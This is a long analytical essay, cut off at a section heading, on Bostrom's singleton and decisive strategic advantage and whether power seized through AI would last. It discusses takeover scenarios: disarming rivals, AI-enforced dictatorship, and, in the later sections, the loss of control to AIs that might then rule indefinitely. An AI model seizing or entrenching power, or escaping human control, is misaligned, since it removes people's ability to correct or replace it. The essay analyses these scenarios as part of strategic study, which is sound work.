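# The singleton, the decisive strategic advantage and the assumption that seized power lasts

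## Two concepts, and the difference between gaining power and keeping it

In writing on the long-term future and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. Both terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They matter to the debate over who should build advanced AI and how fast, because a country that expects a rival to gain a DSA has a strong motive to get there first. Some participants in that debate also assume that whoever took over the world would stay in power, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

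Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short if AI systems became good at designing better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and it is now called an "intelligence explosion".

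### The singleton

By the late 1990s Bostrom was applying the word "singleton", which in set theory means a set with exactly one member, to world orders. In a message titled *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He said that a singleton need not have a single mind, and he tied the idea to "global efficiency". His example of a future without a singleton was a race to colonise space, described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the competitors waste the resources they are racing for.

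The purpose of a singleton is easier to see in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), where it appears near the end of an argument about evolution. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve very fast. Some would spend part of their resources on things people value, such as play, and others would spend everything on competing. The first group, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, would lose ground and might die out. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind any society that didn't. Protection works only if nobody can opt out, and Bostrom concluded that this may require a single independent agent at the highest level. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes the same argument at length.

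In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) then generalized the concept. He identifies the ability to solve global coordination problems as the property all singletons share. In these problems, many independent parties each act sensibly but together produce a result that none of them wants, as in an arms race.

The concept of a singleton covers more than a world dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten, and a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that outsiders gain by joining until everyone has joined. A singleton can be as internally diverse as a liberal democracy. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, loosely describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly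 like one coherent agent.

Several of these routes involve no conquest. States could build a singleton by treaty over a century, or one could emerge as cultures drift towards the same values. A singleton can therefore form without anyone seizing power, and an actor able to seize power may not go on to form one, as the history of the second concept shows.

### The decisive strategic advantage

The DSA came later and had a narrower purpose. Mateusz, in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, and the blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, both trace the phrase to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the chapter that introduces it, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project will get to "dictate the future", as Katja Grace (2014) summarises it for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Grace splits this into two questions: whether a project will attain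 a DSA, and whether it will use the DSA to form a singleton. The DSA is an ability, and forming a singleton is one way its holder might use it.

Whether a project attains a DSA depends on its lead over the next one. Grace reports from the book that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. That might be enough if progress accelerates steeply, because a project that starts just behind could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Grace herself cautions that the world's AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without anybody holding a DSA. Different owners might control different copies, and a DSA requires somebody who can use the combined capability as a unit.

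*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) also treats gaining a DSA and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate, consecutive steps, and assumes that the existence of an AI with a DSA is not yet a major catastrophe. pimpale would prefer to include an actor's willingness to use its advantage in the definition. A bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity might be acceptable to a terrorist group but unthinkable for a democracy, so under this definition it could give a DSA to the terrorist group but not to the democracy.

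A DSA is also relative to its time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. An advantage can therefore stop being decisive even if its owner loses nothing, because everyone else has advanced.

Many people who rely on the idea never use the phrase. Mateusz points out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both as equivalent to a DSA and describes their concern as how the United States can make its values dominate the world's future. That description goes well beyond the two phrases, because a country can have military superiority at one date without dominating at every date after it.

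### Four questions about lasting domination

Take the sentence "whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world forever". Someone who believes it has said yes to three questions and given an extreme answer to a fourth:

- Did anyone gain dominant power?
- Does that power reach the whole world?
- Can the holder keep it, both from rivals outside and from opponents inside?
- For how long?

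An actor may be able to gain power without being able to keep it, and people noticed this early. In the comments under Grace's summary, one reader proposed that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by attacking Soviet cities with its first atomic bombs and quickly building more. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany. Grace thought it plausible for a country but hard for any small group within it. An anonymous reader added that it would have been "very hard for them to KEEP domination". The first two readers were arguing about whether the United States could have gained power, while the anonymous reader's objection applies even if the attack would have worked.

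Reach should be considered separately because it affects a regime's chances of keeping power. Bostrom observes that in a world of many states, a state that adopts a ruinous system might be overtaken or invaded, some of its people might leave, and its reformers can use more successful societies as a model. None of these correctives operates under a bad singleton. A dictatorship over half the world therefore faces pressures that a dictatorship over all of it would escape, so evidence about how the first kind of regime falls applies only partly to the second. The evidence about trouble from inside still applies, so the question of keeping power has two parts, one about external threats and one about internal ones.

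Keeping power is also easily confused with keeping it for long. A ruler who can defeat every challenger alive today can keep power for now, but the challengers of the next century will have different weapons and allies. The fuller version of the EA Forum's entry suggests that domination may require "unassailability by existing or future attacks", and nearly all the difficulty is in withstanding the future ones.

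How long seized power lasts also affects how bad the seizure is. In 2002, Bostrom sorted disasters by severity and put a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" among those from which humanity could eventually recover. The same regime with no end, even if it took power in the same way, would belong with extinction among the disasters that permanently destroy humanity's potential.

Some definitions of the DSA and the singleton include keeping power as well as gaining it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows the DSA to having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents, which includes keeping power from rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and applies the term to a state in which the leader can maintain its advantage "indefinitely". pimpale describes the singleton as a "permanent world government",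 although a singleton need not be a government in the ordinary sense or, on the term's plain meaning, permanent. Two people can therefore agree that a project will attain a DSA when one means only that its attack will succeed and the other means that it will hold power for the rest of history.

The term "lock-in" also belongs to the fourth question. A feature of the world is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has shrunk greatly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes "authoritarian lock-in" as an outcome to avoid, but lock-in need not involve a ruler. An official religion might remain locked in long after the dynasty that imposed it had gone.

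### A state with a one-year lead

Suppose a state gains a one-year lead in AI, uses it to disarm its rivals, and then purges its own government of anyone who might resist. Its leader dies forty years later.

The one-year lead alone does not settle any of the four questions. A lead gives power only through what the AI can do by the end of it, and opinions differ on how much difference a year makes. Aschenbrenner, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks that mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because they might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) casts more doubt on this, arguing that very advanced AI might well give a DSA over a competitor that has only today's systems, but not over one whose AI is slightly behind the leader's. The example assumes that a year is enough.

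Once the state has disarmed the rivals it has found, it has gained power, and its dominance is no longer only a possibility. Whether that power reaches the whole world depends on whether it found all of them. If one middling country has kept a few missile submarines hidden, the state runs most of the world and has to bargain over the rest.

Disarmament also helps the state keep its power against outside rivals, but only partly, because the disarmed countries still have their engineers, their universities and whatever they managed to copy of the leader's AI. To stay on top, the state needs something like the ability that pimpale includes in the DSA, to stop every other actor from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The state needs to confiscate existing missiles only once, but it has to keep stopping research year after year.

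The purge targets opponents inside the state, whom the disarmament did not affect. It is a case of entrenchment, meaning anything a holder of power does to become harder to remove. But a purge removes only the people the leader suspects at the time, not officials hired later, and it tends to leave the people who carried it out in strong positions. The leader dies forty years after the purge, when officials who were thirty that year are seventy and most of the government has been hired since.

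When the leader dies, how long the power lasted depends on whether we mean the leader's power or the state's. The leader's rule ended after forty years, but the state's may or may not have ended with it. The ruling party might install a successor the same afternoon and rule for centuries, or two generals might split the army and fight each other while a disarmed country rearms. The one-year lead, the disarmament and the purge are the same in both histories. Someone who knew everything about the first year would have known that the state had gained power and how far that power reached, but could only have forecast how long it would last.

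Even the history that goes better for the state does not establish that its power is permanent, which here means lasting as long as civilisation does. Forty years in power show only that the order can last forty years, and the same limit would apply after four hundred. No observer can ever look back and confirm that the power was permanent, so the case for permanence always has to rest on an argument about what will protect the holder in the future.

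Such arguments exist, and AI makes some of them stronger than they would be for any past empire. An AI system in the leader's place would not die of old age, though the disarmed countries would still need watching. Bostrom also suggested in 2005 that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to prevent others from catching up. If that is right, the advantage that wins power can also defend it, at least against outsiders. For power to last, the advantage would also have to work against people and systems inside the state, and continue to work over time.

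The question is whether a yes to the first of the four questions implies a yes to the other three. If it does, any state, company or machine that gains dominant power also rules everywhere, can keep that power from everyone else, and will have it permanently.

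## What Bostrom's own texts say about permanence

Bostrom never answers in one place whether seized power would last. He comes closest in his 2005 note *What is a Singleton?* and in two chapters of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The two texts define a singleton differently, so a reader who knows only one definition can easily misjudge how much he assumes about permanence.

### The power to prevent any threat

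In the note, Bostrom says a singleton can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, and can "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy". Because this security is part of the definition, an agency that a rival or a mutinous army could still topple is not a singleton, however much of the world it runs.

How much security a singleton needs depends on what "any" covers. An agency has present security if it can stop every threat that exists now, and permanent security if it can stop every threat that will ever arise. Suppose that in 2100 a world government can defeat every army and conspiracy on Earth, but in 2180 some of its own engineers build a weapon it cannot defend against and overthrow it. If a singleton needs only present security, this government was one for eighty years. If a singleton needs permanent security,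 the government never was one. Singletons would then last by definition, but nobody could tell at the time whether one existed.

Even permanent security is a slightly weaker condition than permanence, because it is only the ability to defeat every challenger. A democratic world republic might have that ability forever and still vote to dissolve itself.

Most of the note makes better sense if Bostrom means present security. He counts a friendly superintelligent machine as a singleton if no other entity is powerful enough to threaten its existence or thwart its plans, which compares it with the entities around it. The clearest evidence is in the last paragraph, where he writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". He adds that this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets the singleton stop internal challenges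 from emerging. If every singleton already had permanent security, its stability would be certain and would not depend on better surveillance. Bostrom must therefore think that a singleton can form without being perpetually stable, and may or may not become so later.

Bostrom's suggestion that a technological leader could stop others from catching up points towards permanent security, because it would prevent threats from arising. But the suggestion covers only outside rivals, and he writes that the leader "could" do this, not that it would. For internal threats, he offers just the hope, or the fear, that suitable technology will arrive. He also says that cryptography might work against central control by making some types of singleton harder to form. Presumably it would also help people conspire against an existing singleton.

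Bostrom's main prediction in the note, which he calls the singleton hypothesis, is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. The hypothesis doesn't depend on how long the singleton lasts, so one that formed in 2300 and collapsed in 2400 would make it true.

### Threats that no agency could prevent

*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, raises a different objection to the definition. The post defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat would eliminate every possible agency.

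The most likely threat that no agency could prevent is the end of the universe. In a heat death, for example, entropy reaches its maximum and nothing can process information, so no agency could operate. The blogger also considers the exhaustion of some essential resource, and false vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would expand at the speed of light and could destroy every agency it reached. If any of these threats is real, no agency can prevent all threats to itself, and the blogger concludes that singletons probably lack the power Bostrom gives them. Taken strictly as a definition, Bostrom's wording would then mean that nothing could ever qualify as a singleton.

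The objection is sound against the literal wording. It even casts doubt on present security, because a vacuum bubble could already be on its way. It matters much less for the question of who rules. As the blogger points out, no agency can bring about a universal inevitable threat, because an agency that could cause it could also refrain, so the threat would not be inevitable for that agency. So none of these threats is a rival or a rebel. Heat death would end a singleton and its subjects together, and power that lasts as long as civilisation does counts as permanent. Bostrom could answer the objection by limiting his definition to threats from other agents.

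Threats that are inevitable for only some agencies are a bigger problem. A world dictator with no cure for ageing cannot prevent his own death, a threat that a republic or a machine does not face. Whether a singleton could be permanently secure therefore depends on what kind of singleton it is.

### Why nobody could correct a bad singleton

The note's strongest reason for fearing a long-lived bad singleton is that no rival state, refuge abroad or better example would remain to correct it. Bostrom thinks foreign inventions might eventually reach a stagnating state, but a singleton would have no foreign countries to get them from. He compares this to keeping all one's eggs in one basket.

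He offers these correctives as limits on how destructive a failure can be, not on how long a regime lasts. Removing them protects a bad ruler from invasion and from the embarrassment of a richer neighbour, but civil war and quarrels over succession remain as possible as before. Some regimes might even end sooner, because a stagnating state can survive for a long time on technology developed elsewhere, and a stagnating world would have no outside source. Without the correctives, a bad singleton would be more dangerous and probably harder to remove, but the argument does not show that it would be permanent.

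Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately preserving different societies and regional diversity within itself. People could then leave a failing region, and reformers would again have examples to point to. But a successful region might also become a base for opposition, so a ruler who cared mostly about staying in power would have a reason to avoid this arrangement.

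### From a decisive advantage to a singleton

By 2014 Bostrom's definition of a singleton no longer included the power to prevent threats. Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* defines a singleton "simply" by its ability to solve all major global coordination problems. Neither this definition nor the one he gives for a decisive strategic advantage mentions duration.

Bostrom's worked example shows how a project might go from a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) to a singleton. The "takeoff" is the period in which an AI goes from human level to strong superintelligence, and the "crossover" is the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, three months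 before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a DSA and an opportunity to "parlay its lead into permanent control" by disabling its competitors and establishing a singleton.

The step therefore requires the leader to act. If the leader did nothing, the follower would complete its own takeoff in month eighteen. The leader would have advanced further by then and might still be far ahead, but the DSA alone would not have removed the follower.

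Turning a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) into a singleton also requires a decision to act, and Bostrom spends a whole section on whether the holder would make it. He begins with the United States, which did not do so during its nuclear monopoly, and then asks what holds human leaders back.

One reason is that people value each extra unit of most resources less the more they already have. Few people would stake all their money on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average. An agent that valued every extra unit equally would be indifferent to both, and would accept either one if its odds were any better. An AI might be such an agent, and it might also lack the human habits of settling for a good enough result, refusing certain acts whatever the consequences, and playing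 an expected social role.

Uncertainty also holds people back. Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, so a cautious person will hesitate to take an irreversible step that has no precedent. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might predict the outcome better than people can.

Bostrom also notes that people who seize power together may then turn on each other. Suppose a hundred people are in a position to seize power, and sixty of them can shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Since anyone might end up on the losing side, each of the hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom thinks an AI that is a unified agent would not face this problem, because it has no factions. In an endnote he concedes that the problem may return if a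 group of humans controls the AI, though by then people may have found new ways to bind themselves to an agreement.

The last restraint is that conquest by nuclear war would have destroyed lives and wealth on an almost unthinkable scale. A country that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without injuring anyone, would be far more tempted to try conquest.

Of these restraints, only the conspirators' problem directly concerns keeping power. Bostrom uses it to explain why a group might never attempt a seizure. He does not discuss what would happen if the hundred went ahead, although the same calculation would apply. The twenty who won would still have to worry that a majority of them might turn on the rest.

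### A threshold with the opponents left out

Chapter 6 defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", a name that suggests a claim about how long a singleton lasts. A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient system that took care to avoid its own extinction could use them to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the reachable universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition or competition. Here Bostrom describes a singleton in a third way, as a political structure with enough internal coordination and no external opponents. *Superintelligence 8*, the chapter's entry in Katja Grace's online reading group, shortens this to "being internally coordinated and having no opponents".

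Bostrom thinks the threshold is so low that humanity is well above it today and may have been above it twenty thousand years ago, with stone axes and fire. He admits that this sounds odd, since no singleton could realistically have formed then. The threshold is low partly because he assumes that the singleton has no rivals. A united and patient Stone Age humanity could have worked its way to the stars because it would have had to cope only with nature and its own mistakes. Bostrom sketches several trajectories for a wise singleton, and all of them end in either extinction or astronomical capability. None ends in a split between two rival governments, because the assumption rules that out. The threshold is therefore no evidence that anyone who seized power could keep it.

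A discussion in the reading group is relevant to the other assumption, internal coordination. One participant suggested that several projects might run on the same machine, each with its own goals. Another replied that this arrangement would be fragile, because each party might have an incentive to steal the others' time, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would not have to accept it. If the first participant is right, some AI systems would have internal politics, and Bostrom's exemption for a unified agent would not cover them.

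The chapter also contains his most concrete argument that control could last. An agent without opponents could send out von Neumann probes, spacecraft that use the material of asteroids and planets to build copies of themselves. Over many generations, copying errors might change the probes' goals. Bostrom suggests that the agent could have each probe's software proofread several times before it runs, and use encryption and error-correcting codes to make it arbitrarily unlikely that a random mutation would pass to the next generation. The original values would then govern the use of all the resources the probes had gathered, even after the expansion of the universe had made communication between distant regions impossible. He has in mind a period of at least trillions of years.

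Here Bostrom does argue for permanence, identifying a way control could decay and a method for preventing it. The method works against random errors. It would not stop an enemy from capturing and reprogramming a probe, but the argument begins after all the enemies have gone. The method also would not stop the agent from changing its own goals. Bostrom addresses that in chapter 7, where he argues that most agents have a reason to protect their final goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, although a singleton without rivals would have less need of partners.

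### How far the charge holds against Bostrom

Bostrom does not specify how long a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) lasts, and he asks separately whether its holder would use it. He also writes of turning a "temporary strategic advantage into a permanent singleton". The charge that he treats gaining dominant power and keeping it forever as one event is therefore wrong about the DSA. Later authors who define a DSA as something its holder can keep indefinitely have added that condition themselves.

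The charge has more force for the singleton, at least in chapter 5. Bostrom opens the chapter by contrasting a project that can dictate the future with a world in which nobody secures an "overwhelming and permanent lead". He later writes of "permanent control" and a "permanent singleton". Each time, he links permanence to victory over competitors, and he does not argue in the chapter that the victor would survive the centuries afterwards. A hurried reader could reasonably conclude that a singleton is permanent by nature. One participant in Grace's discussion of the chapter described a singleton, in general, as an entity that "has attained and keeps ultimate power in society".

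Elsewhere in *Superintelligence* Bostrom allows for singletons that end. At the close of chapter 6 he writes that a superintelligence with a DSA could form a "stable singleton", and the adjective would be redundant if all singletons were stable. In an endnote to chapter 7 he considers a singleton that is uncertain of its own stability and so might avoid developing technologies that would help rebels or make its dissolution more dangerous. Both passages are consistent with his use of "might" in 2005.

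Chapter 5 assumes permanence more than it argues for it. Bostrom's supporting arguments appear elsewhere: his 2005 suggestion that a leader could stop others from catching up, the unified AI without factions, and the error-correcting probes. In chapter 11 he adds a proposal from the researcher Carl Shulman that a state could staff its army and police with copies of a loyal digital mind and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its views could drift. Shulman thought this could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a "permanent totalitarianism".

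Together these arguments make a reasonable case that a unified AI that had already defeated its opponents could stay in power for a very long time. They are much weaker for a human group that seized power with AI's help. Shulman's loyal copies might protect such a group from its army and police, but the members would still have to trust one another.

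## The view that a decisive advantage is permanent by nature

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) does not specify how long the advantage lasts. Several later definitions require it to be permanent, so under them a state cannot gain a DSA and later lose it. According to a separate argument, which does not rely on a definition, a DSA would last because a lead in AI reinforces itself until no rival can close it, and the leader can then use AI to suppress every later challenge. This section starts with the definitions because they affect how people read the evidence for that argument.

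### How permanence entered the definitions

In 2005 Bostrom defined a singleton as an agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. At least one popular summary adds the word "permanently" to this definition but still attributes it to him.

The definition of the DSA changed more gradually. Koichi Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, first published in Japanese in 2018, replaces Bostrom's definition with the narrower one about countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents. Takahashi does not mention time, so "all possible moves", like Bostrom's "any threats", might or might not include future ones. He adds that such hegemony is "difficult to overturn", which suggests that he expects it to last but does not consider this guaranteed.

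*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* changes its definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) within a few pages. At first a DSA is enough superiority to achieve overwhelming military and economic dominance, after which its holder "may be able to maintain an unassailable world order". Later the term covers both the ability to neutralise all adversaries easily and the ability to maintain that order, so lasting control goes from a possible result of a DSA to part of its definition. The word "indefinitely" comes from a passage the survey quotes from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who lists the indefinite maintenance of a lead as one of three assumptions behind the strong version of the race scenario and treats it as something that could turn out to be false.

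The survey then suggests that the holder of a DSA could forcibly stop all other AI programmes, and that doing so would "permanently cement" its dominance. This conflicts with the survey's broader definition, because if a DSA already included an unassailable order, the holder's dominance would not need cementing. In support of the "permanently cement" claim, a footnote quotes Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton, which does not contain the word "permanent".

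The most explicit definition appears in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper about how the United States could reassure its rivals. It describes a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely", wording taken from a forthcoming paper by Coates. The first half of this definition is about gaining power, and the second half is about keeping it without any time limit.

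Patell and Guest report that Coates concludes technical conditions make it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. The difficulty they describe is retaliation, because an attacker would first have to reduce the expected harm from a counterattack to a level it could accept. This is an obstacle to gaining dominance, and whether anyone could keep it indefinitely would matter only after someone had overcome that obstacle.

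Other writers leave duration out of their definitions. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that a state has a DSA if it can incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state could meet this condition and lose the ability within a year. In the post on evaluating DSAs, however, Pimpale also required the ability to stop others from developing stronger technology.

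The term therefore has at least two senses. In the weak sense, a DSA is the ability to dominate the world at a particular time. In the strong sense, it also includes the ability to stay dominant indefinitely. If a text shows only that an actor could have a DSA in the weak sense, but draws conclusions that require the strong sense, it leaves out how the actor would keep power.

### Five steps from a lead to lasting rule

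Most of the argument that dominance would last comes from two works. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner urges the United States to reach superintelligence before China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn against such a bid for dominance because rivals would try to sabotage it. The rest comes from Bostrom's point about the missing correctives. The argument has five steps.

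| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| A lead in AI speeds up AI research, so the lead grows | Gaining power |
| A large lead yields weapons that can disarm every rival | Gaining power |
| The leader stops the disarmed rivals from catching up | Keeping power from outsiders |
| With no rival left, outside pressure for change ends | Keeping power for longer |
| AI systems find and control opponents at home | Keeping power from insiders |

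Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done by AI systems without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at a hundred times human speed. If this produced a superintelligence quickly enough, they write, one state could upset the nuclear balance and dominate all the others, which they call a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons.

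Neither of these terms includes a duration. They write that the first mover's advantage might persist "for years—or indefinitely", and that AI surveillance "might enable" an unshakable totalitarian regime. They use something close to the weak sense of a decisive strategic advantage and leave open how long the monopoly would last.

Aschenbrenner goes further, writing that a country months behind on AGI could be "permanently left behind" and that there will be a limited window before someone has "irreversibly pulled away". Within a country, he imagines millions of robotic police officers, nearly perfect lie detectors, and an army that obeys one leader without question. He accepts that no past dictatorship was permanent, but claims that superintelligence could remove "basically all historical threats" to a dictator's rule, including coups and popular rebellions.

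### Whether a lead in AI keeps growing

The claim that a lead compounds is the most important part of the argument, because people use it to conclude both that a leader will gain power and that nobody can take that power away.

Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that an intelligence recursion makes AI research ten times faster overall, so that a decade of progress fits into a year. This is cautious, since their 10,000 fast copies would equal a million human researchers. If one country is a year ahead of another when its recursion begins, it makes a decade of progress over the next year. The other country makes one year's worth and reaches the point where the leader's recursion began. The gap has grown from one year's worth of progress to ten.

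A gap of that kind could matter a great deal in war. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. At ten times the old pace, a head start of two or three years would produce an equally large lead, and Aschenbrenner thinks "a year or two or three" might be enough.

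But the second country now begins its own recursion. Both countries progress at ten times the old pace, and the gap stays at ten years' worth. The second country still reaches every stage one year after the first, just as it did before. More generally, if a follower retraces the leader's path after a delay of *T* years, and *v* is the current pace of research as a multiple of the old pace, then

gap ≈ *T* × *v*

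where the gap is in years' worth of progress at the old pace. It grows while research is accelerating, stays the same while research is fast but steady, and shrinks when research slows down.

This result is weaker than the usual argument claims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a regime in which any gap "could only grow over time", so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. By the calculation above, the gap keeps growing only if *v* keeps rising, and for that each improvement in AI has to bring the next one sooner. A single jump in speed gives the leader a large advantage for a while, but the gap does not keep growing.

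The survey suggests that if research runs short of computing power or energy, AI might ease those shortages too, for instance by designing better chips and producing them faster. Takahashi is more doubtful, because improving the physical machinery requires experiments, and each experiment takes as long as the physical process it studies. Simulation does not always help, since simulating unfamiliar physical properties usually takes longer than observing them.

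Conventional computers also have a minimum energy use. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the chips that Takahashi considered used about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switching operation, so energy use could halve about twelve more times before reaching the limit. Better algorithms, more power stations and reversible computing, which avoids the limit by not erasing information, could extend progress further, but none of them gives a reason to expect endless acceleration. Once research slows, the follower starts to close the gap unless the leader has acted to prevent it.

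The calculation may also overstate the leader's advantage, since it assumes the follower has to repeat the work. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that, with the security American laboratories had in 2024, China could steal the key algorithms or a copy of the finished system and launch its own intelligence explosion. Such a theft could reduce *T* from a year to a few weeks.

The survey's evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The survey, from 2025, says this length doubles every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These figures support the belief that *v* has risen, and so that a lead of six months is worth more than it used to be.

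They are much weaker evidence that AI progress speeds itself up. Progress can also accelerate because people spend more, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. They also distinguish a recursion from the AI-assisted research of their own time, in which humans still did part of the work. A tool that makes human researchers faster might be limited by the humans, and without that limit, progress might still be held back by another, such as the number of experiments a laboratory can run. METR's trend describes the best models available at each date, so it would look the same whether one company was extending its lead or several were improving together.

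A growing lead clearly gives the leader time to act. Takahashi assumes that technology spreads and imbalances of power eventually even out, but he still thinks a DSA could arise by chance. An agent might get a temporary advantage through luck and use it to secure a decisive one before the others catch up. He calls this a "frozen accident". Aschenbrenner's limited window has the same structure. In both accounts, the leader's position lasts because of what the leader does during the window, so the argument depends on whether the leader can disarm its rivals and then hold them back.

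### From a large lead to lasting domination

Many people accept that a large enough lead would produce formidable weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories, swarms of billions of drones, and cyberattacks that could shut down an older military. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, so that weaker countries would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. The main obstacle to a decisive advantage is nuclear deterrence, which Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast constrains even states with very powerful technology.

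These forecasts concern the ability to win a war. Takahashi's definition requires a countermeasure to every possible move, which is much harder. A leader would have to predict what its opponents will do, and in many problems the computation required rises steeply with the number of things to consider. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computation, a country with a thousand times its rival's computing power could look only three moves further. Takahashi concludes that a slight advantage in prediction is far from enough, and that a leader would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else.

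An AI would also have to predict the rest of the world, including accidents that no opponent planned. Making more copies of itself would help only up to a point, because distant copies need time to communicate and agree, and no signal travels faster than light. Takahashi's constraints do not rule out a DSA in his sense, but an advantage as lopsided as the coalition's in the Gulf War could fall far short of one.

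Even after winning a war, a state may not get the political results it wants. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that AI "wonder-weapons" would change war dramatically. But it argues that several constraints on turning military power into political results would remain, and that some might get worse. Aschenbrenner's own example, the Gulf War, supports this. After its 100-hour ground war, the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

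The leader has to keep acting after its victory to hold its rivals back. Aschenbrenner's preferred method is a bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on dangerous technology. He models this on the nuclear non-proliferation agreement, which he describes as "ultimately underwritten by American military power". The other governments would survive and would have an interest in escaping the limits whenever American enforcement weakened.

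Aschenbrenner's account also contains a reason to expect enforcement to become harder. He writes that technology has made destruction cheaper throughout history, and he expects rapid progress after superintelligence to continue the trend. He worries about bioweapons that a terrorist group could afford and about mosquito-sized drones carrying poison. A leader in such a world would have to watch small groups as well as great powers. It would also have better surveillance tools, but nobody knows whether these would improve faster than the weapons. Aschenbrenner treats cheap weapons as a danger to humanity, but they are equally a danger to anyone who hopes to rule indefinitely.

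Disarming every foreign rival would end outside pressure for change but, as with Bostrom's correctives, it would leave revolts at home and quarrels over succession. Obedient machines are supposed to deal with these, because a robot loyal to one person would fire on a crowd when ordered, whereas a soldier might refuse. If the technology works as Aschenbrenner describes, it would remove a cause of collapse that threatened every past dictator.

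It would also add the AI itself, a cause that no past dictator faced. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start a recursion at full speed, losing control of it is "highly likely and the default". They warn that the AIs, not any state, might then win. The fastest way to increase a lead may therefore be the way most likely to make the leader lose power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says the belief that operators can control a superintelligence is central to the view that the first state to build one will dominate. The survey adds that it isn't clear whether a state that wins the race could remain internally stable.

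A defender of permanence could accept the loss of control and argue that the freed AI would rule indefinitely. That may be right, and Bostrom's arguments about a unified agent would support it. But it gives no reason to think the state that began the recursion, or the people in charge of it, would stay in power for long.

### A lead that can be lost

A defender could dismiss most of these doubts as irrelevant by arguing that if a country's lead can disappear, it was never decisive. Examples of lost leads would then not be evidence about a real DSA.

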